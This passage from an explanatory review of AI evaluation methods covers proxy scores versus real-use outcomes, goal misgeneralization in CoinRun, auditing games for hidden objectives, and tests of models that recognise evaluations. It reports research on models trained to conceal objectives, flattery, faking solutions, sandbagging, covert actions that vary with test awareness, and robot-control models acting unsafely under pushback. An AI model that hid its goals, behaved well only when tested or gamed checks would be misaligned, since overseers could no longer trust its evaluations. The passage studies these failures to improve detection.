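Subtracting the noise can also make the estimate badly wrong. Many teams run an A/B test only on changes that have passed some offline check, so their logs leave out the releases with poor scores. The remaining spread can then be smaller than the noise the team subtracts, and in one of Schultzberg's examples the corrected estimate is 1 when the true value is 0.6. The estimate can also be too high if the team grades the same sessions that the A/B test measures, because the errors are then correlated, and a true 0.6 can look like 0.86 or more.

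### When to ship, test or kill a change

Once the team has estimated the relationship, it can turn a measured score change X into a decision. It ships without an A/B test if the probability that ΔV is zero or negative is at most some limit, say 5%. It drops, or kills, the change if the probability that ΔV is positive is at most 5%. Everything else goes to an A/B test. Schultzberg assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution, with an average of 0.5 points for the score and 0.05 for resolution. The shipping threshold then follows in five steps:

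1. The covariance of ΔM and ΔV is √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09) ≈ 0.465.
2. Measured score changes have a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so each extra point of X raises the predicted gain in resolution by 0.465 / 5 ≈ 0.093 points. The prediction is 0.05 + 0.093 × (X − 0.5).
3. The variance of the true effect around this prediction is 0.09 − 0.465² / 5 ≈ 0.047, which makes the standard deviation about 0.216.
4. A normal distribution has 5% of its mass below zero when its mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. The predicted gain must therefore be at least 1.645 × 0.216 ≈ 0.356 points.
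5. Setting 0.05 + 0.093 × (X − 0.5) equal to 0.356 gives X ≈ 3.79.

The score has to rise by about 3.8 points before the team can skip the A/B test. By the same calculation, it has to fall by about 3.9 points before the team can drop a change. With a gain of 2 points, there is still a 19% chance that the release leaves resolution unchanged or lowers it.

With these thresholds, the team ships 7.1% of changes on the score alone and drops 2.5%, so about nine in ten still need an A/B test. The score replaces few A/B tests, even though the evaluation is fairly good and has a log of 200 releases behind it. If the squared correlation were 0.9, the threshold would fall to 2.35 points, and if it were 0.3, it would rise to 6.28. A larger test set also helps, because a more precise X leaves less doubt about ΔM, but it can't remove the doubt about how ΔM relates to ΔV.

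The 5% limit is exact only if the team knows the true averages and variances. In Schultzberg's simulations, which estimate these from 200 releases, the share of shipped changes that fail to help averages 3%, but 13% of the simulated logs produce a rule that exceeds the limit. The normality assumption also matters. If one release in five comes from a hidden group with a weaker link between score and outcome, a rule meant to allow at most 10% failures can allow 26%, even though the overall correlation is estimated almost correctly.

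### Releases of the same kind

All of this assumes that the next release resembles the ones in the log, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the paper. He shows what happens when a team ignores it, using an example with two kinds of release. Within each kind, the score does not predict the outcome. One kind lowers both score and outcome by 3 on average, and the other raises both by 3. If every effect has a variance of 1 within its kind, the pooled squared correlation is 0.81. This correlation comes only from the difference between the two kinds, which the team could tell apart without the score.

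In a more realistic simulation, the squared correlation is 0.72 for prompt edits, 0.02 for model swaps, and 0.27 in the pooled log. If a team applied the pooled rule to model swaps with a 5% limit, 10.6% of the swaps it shipped would fail to help. A rule fitted to model swaps alone would send all of them to an A/B test.

Schultzberg sees comparing benchmark results with people's preferences across very different models as an extreme case of pooling. The large gaps in ability between the models can produce a strong correlation that is of little use for judging next week's prompt edit.

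People can also apply a negative result too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the CAST findings from heart-attack survivors to patients with other heart conditions, for whom no direct data existed. Likewise, a score that a team finds useless for model swaps may still be useful for prompt edits.

### A grader that is less accurate on one version

Random noise shrinks as the team adds test tasks, but a grader's bias does not. Suppose a grader passes 90% of good replies and rejects 95% of bad ones. If it is equally accurate on the old and new versions, it shrinks every true improvement by the same factor, 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85, so an improvement of 2 points is measured as 1.7. This doesn't harm the team's decisions, because the log contains the same shrinkage.

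Now suppose that the new version writes in a style the grader doesn't recognise as well, so the grader passes only 87% of its good replies. The share of good replies rises from 63% to 65%, but the reported scores are

- old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
- new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

A real improvement of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. More test tasks would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. Language-model graders tend to favour their own text, which Schultzberg cites as one documented cause of such differences.

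To fix this, the team can have people label a sample of replies from both versions and use the labels to estimate the grader's accuracy on each. Knowing only that the accuracies differ by no more than 3 points would not be enough, because in this example the true change could then lie anywhere between −3.8 and +3.2 points, and the team wouldn't know its direction.

### Why shipping on scores removes the evidence

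A rule of this kind also stops the team from collecting some of the data the rule relies on. Before the team adopts it, every release in the log has both a score and an A/B result. Afterwards, the team runs A/B tests only on releases whose score changes fall in the middle range. With a 10% limit, Schultzberg's team would test changes that move the score by between −3.0 and +2.9 points. It would ship changes with larger gains because of their scores, so it would have no A/B results for them.

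If those large gains stopped helping users, the remaining A/B tests could look the same. Schultzberg proves that the tested releases are compatible with any failure rate from 0 to 100% among the untested ones, unless the team assumes its model of the relationship is correct.

His remedy is a randomized audit, in which the team A/B tests a random fraction of the releases it would have shipped on the score alone. The selection has to be random because releases chosen for looking suspicious would not represent the rest. The audited release can go out to most users at once while a small group keeps the old version, so the audit doesn't delay the release. The team then compares the result with a prediction made in advance, which in the support example is that shipped releases raise resolution by 0.38 points on average. If the audited releases persistently do worse, the team goes back to A/B testing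 every release.

Schultzberg simulated a team that considers 150 changes in each period and ships about 19 of them based on their scores. From the seventh period on, score gains beyond 2 points reduce the benefit to users instead of increasing it. The share of shipped changes that fail to help rises to 31%, although the shipping rule is meant to keep it to at most 10%. A monitor that uses only the ordinary A/B tests detects the shift in 1.7% of the runs. When the team audits 40% of its shipped releases, a similar monitor detects it in 96% of the runs, with a median delay of three and a half periods. The number of harmful releases after the shift then falls from 59 to 23 per run.

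An audit rate of 40% is high and would remove much of the savings that made the rule attractive. Schultzberg does not settle on a best rate. A lower rate would still expose the problem eventually, but more bad releases would go out first.

### The test on Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg also tried the method on real experiments. Upworthy, a media site, randomly showed its readers different headlines for the same article and recorded which ones they clicked. He kept 183 comparisons between two headlines from a public archive of these tests. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated each headline from 0 to 100 for how clearly it told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the click rate.

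Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise should have reduced the squared correlation only to about 68% of its true value. Corrected for noise, it was still 0.023. The rule for a 10% risk would have required the rating to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline went to an A/B test. The samples for the ten types of headline change (9 to 27 comparisons each) were too small to establish any relationship within a type.

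This is weaker evidence against offline tests than it may seem. The rating rewarded headlines that give away the point of the article, but readers often click because a headline withholds it, so there is no reason to expect ratings and clicks to move together. The exercise does show that the rule stops a team from acting on a precise score that has little to do with the outcome. However, it tested headlines, not releases of a language-model product. The paper gives no example of the method working on such a product, and its favourable numbers all come from calculations and simulations.

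### Choosing the outcome

Measuring in use helps only if the team measures the right thing. OpenAI ran an A/B test of its GPT-4o update, and the users who tried the sycophantic version seemed to like it. Engagement and revenue would both count as outcomes under Schultzberg's definition, and flattery could raise either one. A company could follow his whole procedure and learn to predict accurately a number that is a poor surrogate for what it wanted.

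Schultzberg's *When Proxy Metrics Break* (2026) describes a team that raised a short-term measure by 20% and later found that the long-term measure had barely moved. Spotify cares about whether listeners stay, which takes months to see, so its teams use earlier signs, such as how many songs people mark as liked. A bigger "like" button raises that number without giving anyone better music. Schultzberg recommends that teams use several different short-term measures and check major changes against the long-term one. The true outcome of a conversation with an AI system is harder to observe than whether a listener comes back.

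### Cost, delay and harm to users

The most common objection to this view is that measuring outcomes takes a lot of data, time and money. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming write that the number of patients, the length of follow-up and the cost of trials are powerful incentives to measure something else. In the support example, if about 80% of tickets end in a true resolution, an A/B test needs roughly 36,000 tickets for each version to reach a standard error of 0.3 points, which is still as large as a typical effect. A small company may never have that many tickets. The test also has to wait seven days for repeat contacts.

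Part of the reply is that a team can release a change while it waits. Schultzberg reports that Spotify often releases a change to 90% of users after an A/B test and keeps the other 10% on the old version for several weeks, so it can measure retention at six weeks. However, most users then have the change before anyone knows its long-term effect.

A more serious objection is that measuring harm in use means letting it happen. Fifty-six patients died on the two CAST drugs, 34 more than in a placebo group of nearly the same size. The trial can be defended on the grounds that doctors were already prescribing these drugs widely, so without the trial more people would probably have died and nobody would have known why. The same defence works for a support assistant that the company would otherwise release to everybody, but not for a model that might help someone carry out an attack, because no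 developer could justify releasing it to a random tenth of users to find out whether it does.

Fleming and DeMets propose that researchers can use surrogates to choose which drugs are promising enough for a large trial. The large trial should then measure what matters to patients, except in the rare cases where someone has rigorously validated the surrogate. For AI products, this would mean that developers use tests before release to screen out dangerous or plainly worse versions, then use outcomes to determine whether the remaining versions are better. This seems right for ordinary quality, but for the worst harms it relies on tests that nobody can validate by outcomes.

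### Too few comparable releases

A product team may edit its prompts every week, but a developer replaces its flagship model only a few times a year, and each new model may differ from the last in important ways. OpenAI's study of deployment simulation had three releases to score. In Schultzberg's simulations, the promised limit did not hold in a fifth of the logs, even with 100 releases of one kind.

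Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, suggest a way to use a shorter record. They work at Meta, which also relies on quick stand-ins for slow outcomes. Their method treats the gap between the stand-in and the true result in each past experiment as a random draw. It estimates the average gap and how much the gap varies, then uses these estimates to adjust the next result.

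Suppose that in four past releases a grader overstated the gain in resolved tickets by 0, 1, 1 and 2 points. The average gap is 1. The gaps have a variance of 0.5, and if sampling noise accounts for 0.3 of that, the remaining 0.2 is real variation between releases. A fifth release now shows a graded gain of 3 points with a standard error of 0.5. Taken at face value, the 95% interval runs from 2.0 to 4.0. The adjusted interval is

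3 − 1 ± 1.96 × √(0.5² + 0.2) = 2 ± 1.3,

or from 0.7 to 3.3. With only four releases, the estimates of 1 and 0.2 are themselves shaky, so Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues repeat the calculation many times on random resamples of the past releases to take that uncertainty into account. They also check the method by hiding one past experiment at a time, predicting its result from the others and seeing whether the predicted and measured intervals overlap.

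This makes better use of a short record and requires only summary results, which companies tend to keep. But its target coverage is an average over releases like the past ones, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a fifth release that is unlike the other four. A team can collect enough outcomes from weekly prompt edits to find out whether its score can be trusted, but it usually can't do so for a new flagship model with new abilities. Requiring a record of comparable releases then means requiring an A/B test for every such model.

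## The view that scores cannot show what a model has learned to pursue

An A/B test of a new model covers only the situations users meet while the test runs. Suppose two support assistants resolve the same share of tickets, both before release and in use. One has learned to fix the customer's problem, and the other has learned to offer a refund, which customers accept just as happily. Their scores will be the same as long as the company can refund everything it sells. If it starts selling something non-refundable, the first assistant will still work, but the second will offer refunds the company won't give.

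A score does not identify the rule a model follows. People who hold this view therefore want a check to use the training history and the model's internals as well as scores. The internals are its weights and its *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the argument formally. Let θ be a hypothesis about how a model would act in every possible interaction, and let P_θ be the distribution of test results that θ predicts. A finite set of tests verifies θ only if every other hypothesis θ′ predicts a different distribution. If P_θ = P_θ′, no analysis of the results can distinguish the two hypotheses, even though they may predict different behaviour everywhere outside the tests. A model that recognises tests makes this problem worse, because it may behave well only when tested. To show that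 such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned the small language model Llama-3.2-3B. The tuned model complied when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. Santos-Grueiro still accepts that tests can find failures and limit how often a model breaks a rule under the tested conditions.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, trace the ambiguity to training. A trained model falls short of the best possible one because the network cannot represent the best function exactly, because the training data are only a sample of the world, and because training stops before it finds the best weights. In practice none of these errors is exactly zero, so they conclude that a trained model almost surely fails to satisfy its objective. Taken literally, this conclusion matters little, since it also applies to a model that misses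 the optimum very slightly. The sampling error matters most here, because far more models fit the sample than fit the world.

### Underspecification

Researchers usually judge a trained model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but aren't used in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. The choice among those models is then more or less arbitrary.

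They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. The team then tested all 50 on ordinary held-out photographs, on severely damaged versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

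| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The copies had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracies spread more than 20 times as widely on pixelated ones. If those accuracies follow a normal distribution, about one copy in 20 scored outside 15% to 24%. The ordinary score did little to predict which copies would be most accurate on damaged images, since none of its correlations with the damage tests was clearly different from zero. On ObjectNet the copies had similar accuracy, but two copies typically gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

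The seeds matter to the argument because they rule out the more familiar explanation that the models learned a shortcut from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any well-trained copy would probably have done the same, because the marks helped on the training data. The ImageNet copies, trained from different seeds, differed from one another, so the data alone cannot explain which copies were more robust, and reading the training record would not have revealed it.

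The same thing happened with a medical product, a classifier for diabetic eye disease. Ten copies, again trained with different seeds, varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test (p = 0.007).

D'Amour and colleagues recommend that developers test explicitly for each behaviour that matters in use. Their result is a strong reason not to rely on a single held-out score, but on its own it supports running more tests rather than looking inside the model.

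### Goal misgeneralization and CoinRun

A classifier that fails on pixelated images has lost an ability, but a model can also keep its abilities and use them for the wrong end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls this *goal misgeneralization* and demonstrates it in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates widely varied levels, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

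The trained agent reliably reached the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place within reach, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right, which in training earned exactly as much as going for the coin. The reward was correct throughout, so stating the designers' goal better would not have helped.

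Even with the coin moved, the score was easy to misread as partial success. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent, included to show how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%.

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that must hold for this failure to occur:

- Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust abilities. Otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves, and it fails at everything when the environment changes.
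- Some proxy must go along with the intended reward in training and come apart from it later.

Almost every realistic task meets both conditions, but an agent may still learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect it to learn a proxy instead when the proxy is easier to learn, for instance because it brings reward more often. In another of their games, agents earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The agents trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In later levels with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys, although half were useless.

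To define what it means for an agent to pursue a goal, the paper compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. Either the agent is aiming at some reward R, or it follows a policy with no aim. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R),

where the sum runs over possible rewards and η(R) is the prior probability of each. A similar sum over aimless policies gives p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization means that the agent earns little reward in the new environment while p_agt is larger than p_dev. In a small grid world, a path to the place where the goal used to be had −log p_agt = 14.1 and −log p_dev = 30, so the agent was clearly aiming at something. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours no aim. The sums quickly become too large to compute in complex environments,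 so the definition is not yet a practical test for a language model.

### How far varied tests narrow the possibilities

An obvious reply is that developers can choose tests on which the rival rules disagree, and that a few of these give more evidence than any number of ordinary tests. For example, the CoinRun agent might seek the coin or just move right. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds between these rules by the ratio of its probabilities under them. With the coin at the far right, both rules predict success, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same however many levels are run. With the coin moved, an agent that ignores it misses it about 45% of the time, going by the baseline above. If a real coin-seeker would miss it 5% of the time, a single miss multiplies the odds in favour of "moves right" by 0.45 / 0.05 = 9.

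Variety in training can also prevent the wrong rule from forming. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably, and more variation helped further. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with them spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level. However, it is hard to know in advance how much variety is enough. In a maze game with cheese as the reward, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept using the location as a guide until that region was quite large.

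Tests of this kind only separate rules that somebody has thought of. The training history seems most useful for identifying those rules. Anyone who looked at the CoinRun training levels could see that the coin and the right-hand wall always appeared together, and could then design a test to separate them. But the history doesn't show how a model resolved the ambiguity. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in the training levels had favoured colour over shape.

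A developer also doesn't have to eliminate every rival rule. Rules that differ only on inputs nobody will send are harmless, so the refund-offering assistant is a problem only if the company might sell something non-refundable. The argument from identical scores is strongest when a model will face conditions that nobody tested, or when it can tell whether it is being tested.

### Audits for hidden objectives

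Finite tests cannot prove that a model's objective matches the intended one, and other evidence may not prove it either. Researchers study whether other evidence can reveal a model's objective through *auditing games*, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden objective and another group tries to discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high ratings from the reward models that rate answers in training, and to conceal this. Three of four teams found the objective, using techniques that included the *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations down into features that people can label. The game shows that such a search can succeed, but one model and four teams are too few to show how often it would.

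Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator so they could repeat the search many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each one by training either on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

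The investigator could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each model went through 16 runs per configuration.

Plain chat found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools worked through the model's outputs, with a second language model generating many varied prompts:

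| Tool added to chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | The model continues raw text with no chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The model continues an answer whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |

When the investigator had to write its own prompts for these tools, they did no better than plain chat. The investigator often didn't use the tools, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never tried that option.

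Tools that read or alter activations gave mixed results. On models trained on documents, five such tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% after the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points after the stronger training. The hardest models were those that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. Average success on them was 22.2%, and no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Steering activations towards honesty lowered success overall, to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have.

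Sparse autoencoders did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 with the autoencoder, but in 15 with prefilling and the second model's help. On a model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder showed features related to programming contests, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions.

The results of Sheshadri and colleagues therefore support part of this view. A directed search found behaviour that ordinary conversation missed, but mostly by examining the model's outputs. Some of the output tools apparently worked because they recovered traces of the training data. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the investigator had it write user messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then succeeded in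 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that use activations helped with this behaviour.

Outputs alone were also not enough in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where one team had to find models that were deliberately underperforming. Sparse autoencoders and some other techniques looked promising only after the researchers knew which models were underperforming. The researchers do not consider this strong evidence that the techniques would have won the game.

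### Whether internal evidence is valid

Internal evidence has a similar problem to scores, because activations, like replies, come from particular inputs. Two models can have similar activations on every input someone examines and still differ on the next. The weights determine how a model responds to every input, but these audits had no reliable way to read an objective from them.

CoinRun is a simple example of a behavioural test correcting misleading internal evidence. The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were high at the end of a level whether or not a coin was there, and highest beside the wall. Anyone who looked only at these estimates would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times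 it got there.

Planted objectives may also be unusually easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They planted each quirk by several training methods and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often. The internal tools' success still varied widely with the training method. The tools often did worse when the team had worked the quirk into the model's original training, which is probably closer to how unwanted behaviour arises. They also did much worse on most models that had learned a quirk from another model's answers. A tool's success rate in an auditing game may therefore depend as much on how someone planted the objective as on the tool.

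There are also doubts about the tools themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained ones, and did about as well when features were used to edit a model's behaviour (0.73, compared with 0.72 for the trained ones). Trained autoencoders may still find something real, but the result shows that the usual scores for these tools can't establish that they do, which is again a problem of construct validity.

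*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested internal tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the code returns values from 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, it made this mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently misled it.

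The researchers collected thousands of such investigations and turned them into a prediction task. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use one of three tools, including a sparse autoencoder, for reading the target model's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions on either of the two main target models, and the result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

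Karvonen and colleagues suggest why these tools did better in auditing games. A planted objective often shows up in the activations as something foreign, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt, but the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The tools typically picked up both the cause and the behaviour but not the link between them. In one tool's descriptions, the researchers found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

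Asking the model doesn't seem to solve this problem. The researchers trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Each predicted its own changes no better than the other model predicted them after training on the same data, so there was no sign that either model could use private knowledge of itself.

The experiment left out tools that alter activations, because altering them comes close to simply trying the edit. It also used only questions that anyone with access to the model could answer by trying the edit. Internal tools would be most valuable where no such check exists, such as when finding out whether an unstated suspicion of being tested changed a model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues regard the failure on questions with known answers as a bad sign for these harder cases.

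## Do results carry over from tests to real use?

A test result is direct evidence only about the environments where the test was run. The three views disagree about when it is safe to draw inferences from it about other environments. Kaur names three requirements for doing so safely. The test needs enough cases to detect a difference that matters, the cases must represent those that will arise in use, and the model's good behaviour must extend beyond the cases in the test. The number of cases is the easiest to check, because a developer can calculate how many are needed.

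### How many clean trials rule out a rare failure

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of cases and a tester runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, or 1 in 333. A model that fails once in 500 cases would still have a 13.5% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing all 1,000 trials, so the tester can't rule out that rate without about 1,500 clean trials.

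Kaur makes the same calculation for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests:

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 trials show no failure | Clean trials needed to exclude the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Zero failures in AdvBench's 520 trials is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. Someone who initially thought rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 were equally likely would still give the higher rate a probability of about 44% after seeing this result.

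Skilled red-teaming can provide the same evidence with far fewer trials. Kaur imagines a campaign that gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, since 0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds between a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a rate of 1 in 2,000 by as much. These percentages for the campaign are illustrative, and a developer could learn the real ones only by running it on both models known to be unsafe and models known to be acceptable. Kaur reports that almost no developer publishes such a check. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

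### Dependent and unrepresentative cases

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, but tests often contain many variants of a few templates. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 40 templates with 25 variants each, and the correlation between results within a template is 0.1. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4, which leaves about 294 and raises the bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation and recommends a model in which each template has its own failure rate, which gives a bound of about 0.6% here. If all variants of a template always passed or failed together, there would be only 40 independent trials, and the bound would be about 7%.

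No such correction exists for test cases that don't represent real use. If a model fails only on a kind of input that is common in use but missing from the test, the test will find no failures, however many prompts it contains. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other but 0.057 against the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks are unlike ordinary use, as would be expected of collections of harmful requests. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

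Deployment simulation avoids much of this problem by taking its prompts from real conversations, but it needs an environment that already has users. A developer who wants to use a chat model to control a robot, for example, has no record of real use to take prompts from.

### From chat to robot control

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether safe behaviour in chat carries over to robots. Each of its eleven tasks pairs a harmless instruction with a hazard in the scene, such as a request to light a candle just below a curtain. Each task comes in six settings, ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. If the model declines, a scripted operator pushes back up to three times without adding information about the hazard. Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in the first chat setting to 47% in the simulator.

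| Model | Unsafe in chat | Unsafe in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25% | 23% |

The first three, all open-weight models (anyone can download their weights), account for the whole increase. The chat results carried over well for the other three, but a developer who had seen only the chat column could not have known which models would change, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash looked as safe there as the two GPT models.

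The models usually noticed the hazard, since they flagged it before acting in 73% of unsafe episodes. Alt suggests that developers train models for safety mostly in conversations, and that the closed models may have had more safety training as agents. The experiment can't test this explanation.

Part of the increase could in principle come from the scoring, because a language model graded the chat answers while the simulator recorded what the arm did. But when Alt checked 50 graded answers by hand, all 33 that the grader had called safe were safe, so the check gave no sign that the grader missed unsafe answers. The model also did not get quite the same information in every setting. In the candle task, the text log gave the curtain's height above the wick, but the model had to judge it from a photograph. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never lit the candle when controlling the robot from the text log,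 but always lit it when using the simulator's images.

### Recognising a test and behaving differently

Evaluation awareness can make even a realistic test misleading, but only if it changes what the model does. So researchers need to measure both whether a model recognises tests and whether it then behaves differently.

Asking a model whether a conversation looks like a test doesn't reveal whether it noticed while it was working, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out. Searching its written reasoning misses anything it didn't write down. Researchers can also look in its activations for signs that it thinks it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthropic that found such signs in about 26% of problems from one coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations that users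 had agreed to share.

The most direct evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They had trained models to take fewer covert actions, in which a model hides what it is doing. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the training reduced covert actions in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested and decreased when they introduced it.

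Because the researchers altered the reasoning themselves, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be. It implies that some of the improvement after training came from the models' awareness of being tested. But the models were still in a test when the researchers edited out their suspicion, so the experiment doesn't show how often the trained models would act covertly in real use.

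*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results from other experiments. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness of being tested had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety test called FORTRESS. In another study, models trained on documents about how evaluations are designed scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. The effect probably depends on the model and the behaviour, and may be present even when the model's reasoning doesn't show it.

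In the robot tasks, Alt found that awareness of being tested had no systematic influence on outcomes. Among episodes with visible reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of the single-answer episodes and 6% of those in which they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But these figures seem to pool all six settings, and suspicion was more common in settings where unsafe actions were rarer, so the settings may explain part of the gap. In one episode, the model wrote that it was in a simulated evaluation, considered that refusing might be the correct answer, and then poured bleach into hydrochloric acid.

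Stated awareness also can't explain much of the difference between settings. Unsafe actions rose by 22 points from the single-answer settings to step-by-step control, while stated awareness fell by 13 points. Even if suspicion lowered unsafe actions by the full 15 points seen in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the fall in awareness would account for only 0.13 × 15 ≈ 2 of the 22 points.

### The evaluation differential

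Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the change in behaviour directly, whatever causes it. Let P_T be the rate of some behaviour when a model does a set of tasks in test-like contexts, and P_D the rate when it does the same tasks in contexts that resemble ordinary use. The evaluation differential is

ED = P_T − P_D.

Suppose a model deceives its operators in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. If ED (the test rate minus the rate in use) is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5% − (−20%) = 25%. The claim is then false, even though the test rate was well below 10%.

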